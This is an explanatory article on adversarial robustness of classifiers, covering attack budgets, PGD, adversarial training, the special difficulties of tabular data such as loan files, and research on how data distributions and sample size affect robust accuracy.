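# Heterogeneous data and adversarial robustness: why results from one dataset may not hold on another

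## Adversarial examples and heterogeneous data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gets it wrong. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that such alterations fail. Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples for spam filters by 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The subject grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that accurate deep networks misclassified images indistinguishable from ones they got right.

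Most research since then has used images. Image data are homogeneous because every feature is a pixel's brightness, measured on the same scale. Loan files, patient records and network logs are heterogeneous because they mix numbers with categories, contain fields that an attacker cannot alter, and follow rules that relate one field to another. Findings about robustness may therefore not carry over from photographs to loan files, or even from one lender's files to another's.

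Take an invented loan application from someone who would default on the loan:

| Field | Value | Kind of field |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $48,000 | number |
| Loan amount | $12,000 | number |
| Term | 36 months | 36 or 60 only |
| Monthly instalment | $387 | follows from amount, term and a 10% interest rate |
| Open credit accounts | 6 | whole number |
| Total credit accounts, open and closed | 14 | whole number, never below open accounts |
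| Housing | rents | category: rents, owns, has a mortgage |
| Credit bureau score | 660 | outside the applicant's control |
| Months since last missed payment | blank | missing |

Suppose the lender's classifier uses only three of these fields, each divided by a maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. The applicant's income divided by $120,000 is 0.40, the loan amount divided by $40,000 is 0.30, and the number of open accounts, six, divided by 30 is 0.20. The score is 2 × income − 3 × loan amount − 1 × open accounts, and the classifier approves applicants who score above zero. This applicant scores 0.80 − 0.90 − 0.20 = −0.30 and is correctly rejected.

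### Budget, distance and attack

Suppose an input x has the correct label y, and an attacker alters it by a perturbation δ. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example for the classifier f if f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. If ε is 0.06 for each feature, raising the scaled income by 0.06 and lowering the other two features by 0.06 gives (0.46, 0.24, 0.14) and a score of +0.06, so the defaulter gets the loan. If ε is 0.05, the highest score the attacker can reach is exactly zero, and the application is still rejected. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the correct label, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) spells out.

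The size of δ depends on how distance is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three commonly used distances. The ℓ0 distance is the number of features changed, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one feature. The alteration above has an ℓ0 distance of 3, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.104 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.06. The attacker could instead cut the loan amount alone, by 0.12, to $7,200. That also brings the score to +0.06, with an ℓ0 distance of 1 and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances of 0.12. Of these two changes, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 permits only the first and an ℓ0 budget of one feature permits only the second, so a robustness figure means little without its distance and budget.

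To search for δ, researchers most often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a near-universal test among attacks that rely on gradients. PGD needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives the direction in which to move each feature so as to raise it. For the ℓ∞ distance one step is

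x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any feature that has left the budget back to its edge. With α = 0.04 the first step takes the loan application to (0.44, 0.26, 0.16), where the score is −0.06 and the answer is still a rejection. The second step overshoots to (0.48, 0.22, 0.12), and the projection brings it back to (0.46, 0.24, 0.14), the adversarial example already found.

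### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what a failed attack proves

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. For example, a test set might contain the first application and four others: a defaulter with a score of −0.80, two reliable borrowers with +0.50 and +0.20, and a defaulter wrongly approved with +0.10. The classifier gets four of the five right, so clean accuracy is 80%. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, an attacker can move any score by at most 0.06 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.36. Only the correct answers at −0.80 and +0.50 are safe from such a change, so robust accuracy is 40%.

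The denominator of this fraction varies between studies. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, divide by the number of adversarial examples the attack generates. An evaluator who attacks only the four applications the classifier got right would report 50% for the same model.

With the same classifier and budget, a weaker attack that takes a single step of 0.04 moves a score by at most 0.24. That is enough to change the answer at +0.20 but not the one at −0.30, so measured robust accuracy is 60%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack can only lower it. The worst case can be calculated by hand for a linear score, but Carlini and colleagues note that the exact calculation is usually intractable for neural networks, so evaluators have to approximate it with the best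 attack they have.

Testing a model with an attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and past results show how loose that bound can be. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later built attacks that succeeded every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, which stops gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 published models. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and the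 drop exceeded 10% for 13 of them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes first testing the attack on a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence. If the attack fails there, its failure against the real defence is little evidence of robustness.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did so with a fast method for generating them; Mądry and colleagues used PGD and wrote the aim as one formula:

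minimise over θ the average, over (x, y) drawn from D, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and D the data distribution, which is the probabilities with which inputs and labels occur in a given setting. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Because the formula depends on D, adversarial training optimizes robustness on that distribution and does not guarantee it on any other.

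In the loan example, a training step takes the altered application (0.46, 0.24, 0.14), keeps the label "default", and shifts the weights so that the score falls. If the step subtracts half the altered application from the weights, they go from (2, −3, −1) to (1.77, −3.12, −1.07), and the altered application now scores −0.08, a rejection. The same change lowers the score of a reliable borrower at (0.50, 0.20, 0.20) from +0.20 to +0.05, much closer to an undeserved rejection. According to NIST, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and generating attacks throughout training takes extra computation.

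With this recipe, Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, though the perturbation budget was different for each.

### What separates a table from an image

According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), each value in an image is the same type of signal, while the columns of a table differ in range and type. In the loan application's original units, the successful attack changes income to $55,200, the loan amount to $9,600, and the number of open accounts to 4.2, but this last column only takes whole numbers. Rounding down to four exceeds the budget, because the change is then 0.067. Rounding up to five stays within the budget and still gives an approval, with a score of +0.03, but other attacks may fail after rounding.

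A second difficulty is that two studies can report the same ε but test attackers of quite different strength, because the size of the allowed change depends on the maximum chosen to scale each feature. Here, a budget of 0.06 allows a change of $7,200 in income but fewer than two accounts. If another lender's table includes incomes up to $1.2 million, the same budget allows a change of $72,000.

Housing is a categorical feature, whose values are names. Models commonly receive it as three columns of zeros and ones, and a pixel-style attack might change "rents" from (1, 0, 0) to (0.94, 0.06, 0), which describes no applicant. The smallest real change is a full switch from one category to another, and *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) points out that such a switch can flip a prediction. The switch can also change the correct answer. Dyrmishi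 and colleagues give the example of an applicant who goes from employed to unemployed, for whom a new prediction may be right. There is no natural way to measure how far "rents" is from "owns", or to compare that distance with $1,000 of income, so distance is hard to define for mixed features.

The blank in the last row is a missing value, so there is no number to perturb. Many neural networks need a number there, and a common remedy is to insert the column's average. That average differs between datasets, so two lenders' models can receive different inputs for the same application. Missing values are common in practice, especially in healthcare, according to *TIME* (2025), yet most deep-learning studies of tables do not deal with them.

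Other fields limit which changes an attacker can make at all. The credit bureau score is immutable, because the applicant cannot rewrite the bureau's files. The instalment is subject to a domain constraint, a rule that all valid records satisfy. If the loan amount falls to $9,600, the instalment has to fall to about $310. An application that still gives $387 is inconsistent, and *FraudBench* (2026) observes that financial systems can often reject such records before they reach a model. An adversarial example that satisfies the constraints and leaves immutable fields unchanged is called feasible. These restrictions leave the attacker fewer options, so they might even protect a model.

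Attacks designed for images do not account for any of this. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran one of them, HopSkipJumpAttack, on a table with a categorical field named State, and the results included invalid values; a version with constraints produced only valid ones. The upper bound described earlier holds only if a real attacker could achieve every success that the evaluator counts. If impossible records are counted as successes, measured robust accuracy can fall below the model's robustness to attacks that could actually happen.

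*When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026) reports that tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, still prevail on tabular data. Well-known examples are random forests and XGBoost. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that each node of a tree compares one feature with a threshold, and the ensemble combines the values at the leaves where the comparisons end. Suppose one tree adds 0.2 to the score if the loan amount is below $11,900 and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. Lowering the amount from $12,000 to $11,999 doesn't change the score. The slope is zero there, as it is almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays at its starting point. A careless evaluator would record perfect robustness, even though lowering the amount by $101 raises the score by 0.5.

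Tree ensembles have no gradient to guide an attack, so Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, translated the trees into linear inequalities and used a solver to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. On a handwritten-digit task, boosted trees and random forests were consistently easier to fool than the other models they tried, including a neural network. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also found tree-based models vulnerable. However, digits are images, and the models may rank differently on loan files.

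### A model, a method or a conclusion

A second lender could reuse a trained model, a training method or a conclusion from the first lender's work on robustness.

Borrowing the trained model means applying the same weights to new applicants with the same fields. In the linear example, an attacker can change any correct answer whose score is within 0.36 of zero, and how many applicants fall in that band depends on who applies. The model's robust accuracy can therefore drop even if the model stays the same. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) criticises most work on financial models for testing on a single, stable distribution, which amounts to assuming that models are as vulnerable in a recession as in a boom.

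A second lender that borrows the method trains a new model on its own data. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) did this with loans from a second platform, Prosper. The pattern of gains and losses under the various attacks persisted, although the models were markedly worse at telling good loans from bad. This is evidence that the method transfers, at least between two peer-to-peer lenders, but it does not show that the network trained for the first lender would be useful to the second.

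A finding that one model is more robust than another may not hold on a different dataset. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples, with a neural network on three tabular datasets, using an attack that respects constraints. The kernel machines were more robust on the phishing website and bank marketing datasets, which alone could have suggested a general rule. But the network was clearly more robust on Adult, a widely used dataset, for reasons that are still unknown.

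Evidence that one kind of result holds on a second dataset is not evidence that other kinds do. Suppose that model A has a robust accuracy of 70% at the first lender and model B has 60%. If they reach 45% and 35% at the second lender, A still ranks above B, but both are less robust. If A stays at 70% and B rises to 75%, A is as robust as before but now ranks below B. In either case, adversarial training might help at both lenders if it is repeated on each one's data.

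### A recent and scattered literature

Research on attacks against tabular models is young. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases in early 2025, followed up citations, and found 53 studies that proposed or applied such attacks. The earliest dates from 2018, the yearly count peaked in 2021, and the studies appeared in 46 venues. *The Forgotten Domain*, an essay that accompanies the review, criticizes security researchers for giving far less attention to the models industry uses most, including decision trees and boosted trees, than to vision and language models.

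Much of the work borrows methods from image research. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks in the review, 13 adapt an image attack, and 34 of the 53 studies use an ℓp distance (such as ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) as an attack objective. Forty-four studies consider feasibility to some extent, but only 28 address rules that connect one feature to another. Fifteen studies test transferability, which is whether adversarial examples made on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, also fool the target. These tests don't show whether a result holds on a different dataset.

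The reviewed studies used 61 datasets in total, more than half of which appear in only one study. Some datasets have no plausible attacker, such as the iris flower measurements that Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Twelve studies use a single dataset and another 22 use two, so nearly two thirds of the studies could test whether a finding held on at most one other dataset.

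## MNIST and CIFAR-10 with altered pixel values

Mądry and colleagues reported much higher robust accuracy on MNIST (89.3%) than on CIFAR-10 (45.8%), even though the attacker had the larger budget on MNIST. With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, for CIFAR-10. The best clean accuracies on the two datasets, by contrast, differ by less than three percentage points. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) asked whether the pixel values could explain the gap in robust accuracy.

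Comparing MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly cannot show why robustness results differ between them, because the datasets differ in too many ways. An MNIST digit has 784 grey pixels, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values and shows an animal or a vehicle. Ding and colleagues instead took each dataset separately and altered its pixel values, keeping the pictures recognisable and the labels unchanged. For each altered version, they trained one new network normally and another with PGD adversarial training, then tested both on that version. A drop in robust accuracy between versions therefore cannot come from testing a network on unfamiliar data, as it could if they had tested a fixed model on shifted images.

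Their own baselines on the unaltered data were 95.1% for MNIST and 43.2% for CIFAR-10, a slightly wider gap than the published one.

### Why robust error can change when ordinary error does not

The Bayes error of a data distribution is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on it. It can be above zero, for example if two loan applicants submit identical files and only one repays. Transforming every input with a rule T that never maps two different inputs to the same result does not change the Bayes error, because the best classifier can undo T and then answer as before.

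Robust error, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under attack, can still change under a reversible transformation, because the attack budget ε applies after the transformation. In the loan example, dividing incomes by a larger maximum is reversible, so a classifier can still give the same answers, but the same ε then allows a larger change in dollars.

Ding and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of error diverge almost completely. Each input consists of d independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its label is 1 if the first value exceeds ½, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that checks the first value makes no ordinary errors. Changing the other d − 1 values has no effect on its answer, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the answer only if the first value lies within ε of ½, which happens with probability 2ε.

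Next, label the same inputs by their sum: 1 if the d values add up to more than d/2, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that adds them up again makes no ordinary errors, and a reversible transformation leads from the first problem to the second. The attacker, however, can now move every term of the sum by ε in the same direction, which shifts the total by dε. Few inputs are far enough from the boundary to withstand that, because high and low values largely cancel out. The typical distance of the sum from d/2 grows only with the square root of d, while the attacker's reach grows with d itself. The robust error is therefore at least

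1 − 1/(4dε²)

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and ε = 8/255, the robust error is 6.3% for the first labelling rule and at least 91.7% for the second.

The true figure for the second rule is close to 100%. The proof uses a variance of 1/4 for each value, the maximum for a number between 0 and 1, but a uniform value has a variance of 1/12. With the correct variance, the sum of 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 16. The attacker can move the sum by 96, or six standard deviations.

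The effect depends heavily on the number of features, and tables usually have far fewer features than images do. If each input had nine values, the number of fields in the loan application, the same budget would expose about a quarter of inputs under the sum rule, which is still four times the share under the first rule.

### Concentration of measure

The sum rule is a labelling chosen to be fragile. A broader result applies to every labelling, provided that the data are uniform. Concentration of measure is the tendency of high-dimensional volume to crowd together: once a region takes up a fair share of a space, nearly everything else lies close to it. For a region A that fills at least half of the cube, the points within a straight-line distance ε of A make up at least

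Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + ε√(2π) )

of the volume, where P(A) is the share that A fills and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Ding and colleagues apply this to ten equally common classes and a classifier with perfect clean accuracy. For any one class, the other nine fill 90% of the cube. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the formula shows that at least 99.4% of the cube lies inside those nine classes or within 0.5 of them. The original class fills 10% of the cube, and at most 0.6% of the cube is out of reach, so an attacker can succeed on at least 94% of that class's members. A distance of 0.5 is tiny here, since two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are typically more than 22 apart.

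If the data instead fill a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a budget of 0.09 already leaves at least 97% of inputs open to attack. Ding and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be more like the ball and MNIST more like the cube, which could partly explain the order of the two datasets' robust accuracies.

They also acknowledge that real images are not uniformly distributed. A random point in the cube looks like coloured static, and photographs occupy a minute part of the space, possibly with wide gaps between classes. The theorem gives a reason to expect poor robustness when data are spread evenly through their space, but it doesn't set a limit for any actual dataset. One version of MNIST is a clear counterexample to the idea that high dimension alone rules out robustness.

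### Binarised MNIST and a guarantee

In binarised MNIST, every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues trained a network on it with a method by Wong and Kolter (2018) that computes, for each input, whether it can guarantee that no change within the perturbation budget alters the network's answer. The certified robust error, which is the share of test images without a correct and guaranteed answer, was 3.00%, and clean accuracy was 97.65%. The same method gave a certified robust error of 37.70% on original MNIST and a higher one on CIFAR-10.

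In binarised MNIST, every pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white). The attacker can change a pixel by at most 0.3, which takes a black pixel to 0.3 and a white one to 0.7, so a classifier that first rounds its input recovers the original image exactly. The best possible classifier therefore has the same error with and without an attacker, however many pixels there are. Original MNIST is nearly binary too, but it has grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, and an attacker can push many of those to either side of ½.

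The 37.70% is an upper bound on robust error, because a certificate counts every image for which the proof fails as an error. Attacks may succeed on fewer digits. The PGD-trained network on original MNIST had a robust error of only 4.9% under attack, which is a lower bound. The two figures come from different networks, so they do not bracket a single true value, but they suggest that much of the 37.70% reflects the limits of the proof.

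The rounding argument also applies to tables. A classifier that rounds the loan application's three housing columns is immune to ℓ∞ perturbations below 0.5, but a budget that small excludes a real switch from "rents" to "owns". On a table with many categories, an evaluator could therefore measure high robust accuracy without testing the changes that applicants can make.

### Smoothing and saturation

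Binarised MNIST is one extreme. To study the range between the extremes, Ding and colleagues gradually made MNIST more like photographs and CIFAR-10 more like black-and-white drawings.

For MNIST they used smoothing. They replaced each pixel's value with the average of a small square of pixels centred on it wherever that average was higher. White pixels therefore stay white, and black pixels next to a stroke turn grey. For example, a black pixel goes from 0 to 0.33 if three of the nine pixels in its square are white. The digit keeps its shape but gains a soft border, which widens with the size of the square.

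The clean accuracy of normally trained networks barely changed, staying between 98.5% and 99.3% on all versions, including the binarised one. The robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell from 98.1% on binarised MNIST to 95.1% on the original, 89.6% with a five-pixel square and 83.1% with an eight-pixel square.

For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1:

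x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

The saturation level p controls how the pixel values change. At p = 2 they stay the same. Above 2 they move towards 0 or 1, and at infinity every pixel is 0 or 1. Below 2 they move towards 0.5. For example, at p = 16 a slightly dark pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.09 and a slightly bright one at 0.6 moves to 0.91, so a perturbation budget of 0.031 is negligible compared with the gap between them. At p = 1 the same pixels move to 0.48 and 0.52, and the same budget is enough to turn the bright pixel into a dark one.

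| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Predictions that withstand attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
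| infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Robust accuracy rises from 43.2% on the original photographs to 79.7% on the fully saturated ones. But clean accuracy under normal training drops by almost 15 points in that last row, which suggests that the pictures have lost information, so the comparison is not fair. Level 8 is better evidence because normal training loses only 1.7 points of clean accuracy there, while robust accuracy has already risen by 34.9 points.

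The last column of the table counts the test images on which the attack fails to change the network's prediction, whether or not it is correct. From level 16 on, the attack fails on nearly all the images. Robust accuracy is therefore limited to about 79% at these levels only because the network misclassifies about a fifth of the images even without an attack.

Adversarial training causes some of those ordinary mistakes, lowering clean accuracy at level 16 from 92.9% to 79.9%. This is likely because saturation squeezes together the values near the ends of the scale. Pixels at 0.90 and 0.95 are only 0.007 apart at level 16, well within the attack budget. A normally trained network can still use this difference, but an adversarially trained one has to learn to ignore it.

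These results do not make saturation a defence, because Ding and colleagues treat the saturated images as the original data, and the attacker alters them after saturation. If a company saturated its users' photographs before classifying them, an attacker would alter the photographs before saturation. Increasing a pixel at 0.49 by barely more than 0.01 would then make it white instead of black under full saturation.

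### Fashion-MNIST, edges and exposure

Researchers often replace MNIST, which has become too easy, with Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST with an outline-only version that they made using a standard edge detector.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
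| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

A dataset can be harder to classify and still be an easier test of robustness. Clean accuracy under normal training is lower on the edge images than on the full pictures, as one would expect after discarding the shading, but robust accuracy is much higher. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the full pictures and by 1.1 on the edge images. Someone who tested a new defence only on the edge images could conclude that robustness requires almost no loss of clean accuracy, while someone who used the full pictures would conclude the opposite about the same method.

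Edge detection and heavy saturation are drastic changes, and few real datasets differ in that way. Gamma correction is much more ordinary, since cameras and photo software use it to adjust exposure. It raises every pixel value to a power γ, so a dark pixel at 0.20 becomes 0.38 with γ = 0.6 and 0.11 with γ = 1.4. Ding and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at five values of γ between 0.6 and 1.4. Clean accuracy under normal training barely changed, but both the clean and the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks varied widely. Two datasets of the same objects could therefore give different robustness figures because one was photographed in better light.

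Loan data go through similar steps. One lender might store income in dollars and another its logarithm, and this choice could leave clean accuracy unchanged but affect how much an attacker can alter income within a fixed ε. Ding and colleagues tested only images, so how large the effect would be in tabular data is an open question, but their argument about reversible transformations applies to any kind of data.

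### Two explanations that fell short

Saturation pushes pixel values toward the ends of the scale, which limits how far an attacker can change them. A pixel at 0.5 can go up or down by ε, but a pixel at 1 can only go down, so its range is half as wide. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each halved range halves the total volume of permitted changes. Based on the averages that Ding and colleagues calculated, full saturation halves this volume almost 3,000 times. If the smaller volume were the reason for the added robustness, restoring it should remove that robustness.

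To test whether the limits on pixel values explained the difference in robustness, the researchers let PGD push pixels below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original. The largest drop was on binarised MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%, and the attack became slightly less effective on some smoothed versions. The researchers rejected the explanation on this evidence. A stronger attack than PGD might make better use of the extra room, but an effect large enough to explain the 36-point gap between saturated and original CIFAR-10 should have been visible in these results.

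The second candidate was the distance between classes. Saturation moves images apart, which could leave a wider margin on either side of the classifier's boundary. Ding and colleagues measured this distance by averaging each image's ℓ2 distance to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averaging the smallest tenth of these values within each class. Robust accuracy was generally higher on the altered datasets with larger distances between classes.

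To test whether the distance between classes was enough to determine robust accuracy, they compared datasets with equal distances. They reduced the contrast of original and binarised MNIST, moving every pixel value towards ½ by the same proportion, until the distance matched that of a smoothed version. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% on smoothed MNIST, 94.6% on the reduced-contrast original and 98.6% on the reduced-contrast binarised version. The order was the same at two other matched distances.

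The rounding argument explains the binarised result. Shrinking moved the pixels to 0.09 and 0.91, and a change of 0.3 still cannot move them past 0.5. The average distance between whole images does not reflect this, because it ignores how the distance is spread over the pixels. There is no equally simple explanation for the images in between, and Ding and colleagues say they did not find a definitive one.

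Larger networks did not close the gap. On original CIFAR-10, networks of three widths reached robust accuracies of 35.0%, 45.5% and 43.2%, from narrowest to widest. At saturation level 8, the same three reached 61.9%, 74.9% and 78.1%. The saturated images were far easier to defend at every width, so the effect does not depend on one choice of network. On original CIFAR-10, the widest network also had a robust accuracy of 90.3% on its training images, more than twice its score on the test images, because it had largely memorised how to withstand attacks on those particular images. Adding training images raised the test score with no sign of levelling off, which suggested that the amount of data was limiting robustness.

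### Robust accuracy on standard image benchmarks since then

Later results supported the suggestion about data, and the accuracies from 2019 are now well out of date. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks by Croce and Hein. It lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. As of April 2026, the top entry was a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly better result, with a different type of network and a mixture of real and synthetic images.

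The highest figure for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
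| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The ImageNet budget is half the size of the others, so its row does not show that ImageNet is nearly as easy to defend as CIFAR-10.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher figure, 75.28%, for the CIFAR-10 model it ranks as the most robust on the leaderboard, but RobustBench also lists a stronger attack that lowers that model's score to 73.10%. On ImageNet, the best leaderboard model in Bunzel's comparison scores 62.12%, well below Wang and colleagues' result. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress on these benchmarks seems to have slowed.

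Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 may be impossible to close. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models of many sizes that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power went into training. In a small experiment, people who classified the attacked images also scored around 90%, because the attack had turned about a tenth of the images into pictures of something else or of nothing in particular. The usual assumption that a change within the budget preserves the correct label is false for these images, even though distance is much easier to define for pixels than for a loan file.

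Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the dataset. Bunzel compared robust models with normally trained ones of the same architecture and found an average drop of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

CIFAR-100 is also a useful check on how much pixel values can explain. Its images are small colour photographs in the same format as CIFAR-10's, but they fall into 100 classes instead of ten. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%, about 31 points below the best CIFAR-10 entry. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with nearly the same training recipe on both datasets. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this gap. Of the images that their network classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies 78% correctly under attack on CIFAR-10 and 53% on CIFAR-100. The altered datasets of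 Ding and colleagues are strong evidence that pixel values alone can change robust accuracy by tens of points, but the classes a model has to tell apart probably matter a great deal too.

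## Gaussian and binary data: how many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that much of the robustness a network learns on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to new images, a year before Ding and colleagues found the same. In the 2018 paper, the network classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but on test images it scored about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that robustness has a higher sample complexity than ordinary accuracy, meaning that it takes more training examples to reach, and they used two artificial data distributions to prove it.

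### Two artificial distributions

In the Gaussian model, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. One class lies around an unknown vector θ and the other around −θ:

x = y·θ + σ·z

Here y is the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise z is standard normal and independent in each feature, and σ controls how much the clouds overlap. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical feature averages about +1 or −1 within a class.

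In the Bernoulli model, every feature and every entry of θ is either +1 or −1. Each feature matches the corresponding entry of y·θ with probability ½ + τ. If τ is 0.1, each feature points to the correct class 60% of the time. MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, inspired this model.

Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that ordinary classification is equally easy in both models, with σ of order d^(1/4) and τ of order d^(−1/4). Their theorems concern ℓ∞ attacks. In the table, c is a constant that does not depend on d but differs from row to row.

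| Data | Classifier | Aim | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | linear | ordinary error of at most 1% | 1 is enough |
| Gaussian | linear | robust error of at most 1%, for ε from ¼·d^(−1/4) to ¼ | c·ε²·√d are enough |
| Gaussian | any | robust error clearly below ½ | more than c·ε²·√d / log d are necessary |
| Bernoulli | linear | ordinary error of at most 1% | 1 is enough |
| Bernoulli | linear | robust error below ½ − γ, for ε < 3τ | more than c·ε²·γ²·d / log(d/γ) are necessary |
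| Bernoulli | thresholding, then linear | robust error of at most 1%, for any ε < 1 | 1 is enough |

For a fixed ε, the number of Gaussian examples that are enough for robustness doubles when the number of features, d, quadruples, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy. The number required for linear classifiers on Bernoulli data also grows as about √d, because the requirement in that row has a factor of d but ε is at most of order d^(−1/4).

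### Why one Gaussian example is not enough

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The learner sees one example and uses y·x as its weights, so each weight is the correct value plus noise about five times as large. On a new input, the errors in the weights mostly cancel. The score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

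An attacker can move each feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise in the weights adds up in that sum instead of cancelling. The sum is about 40,700, so the score drops by about 10,200 and the classifier misclassifies slightly more than half of the inputs. If the learner averages three examples, the weights are less noisy, the attacker can lower the score by only 6,100, and the robust error falls to about 0.5%.

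Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack fails once ε·σ/√n is small enough, so n must grow in proportion to ε²σ², which is itself proportional to ε²√d. With 100 million features and σ = 50, the learner needs nearly 120 examples to withstand the same ε. The gap grows without limit as the number of features increases, but it can be small even with thousands of features.

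A better learning algorithm cannot avoid this. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is some vector v. If every entry of v is at most ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract v from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Given only the learner's examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. When examples are few and noisy, the best estimate stays close to zero, so the entries of v are small enough for this attack.

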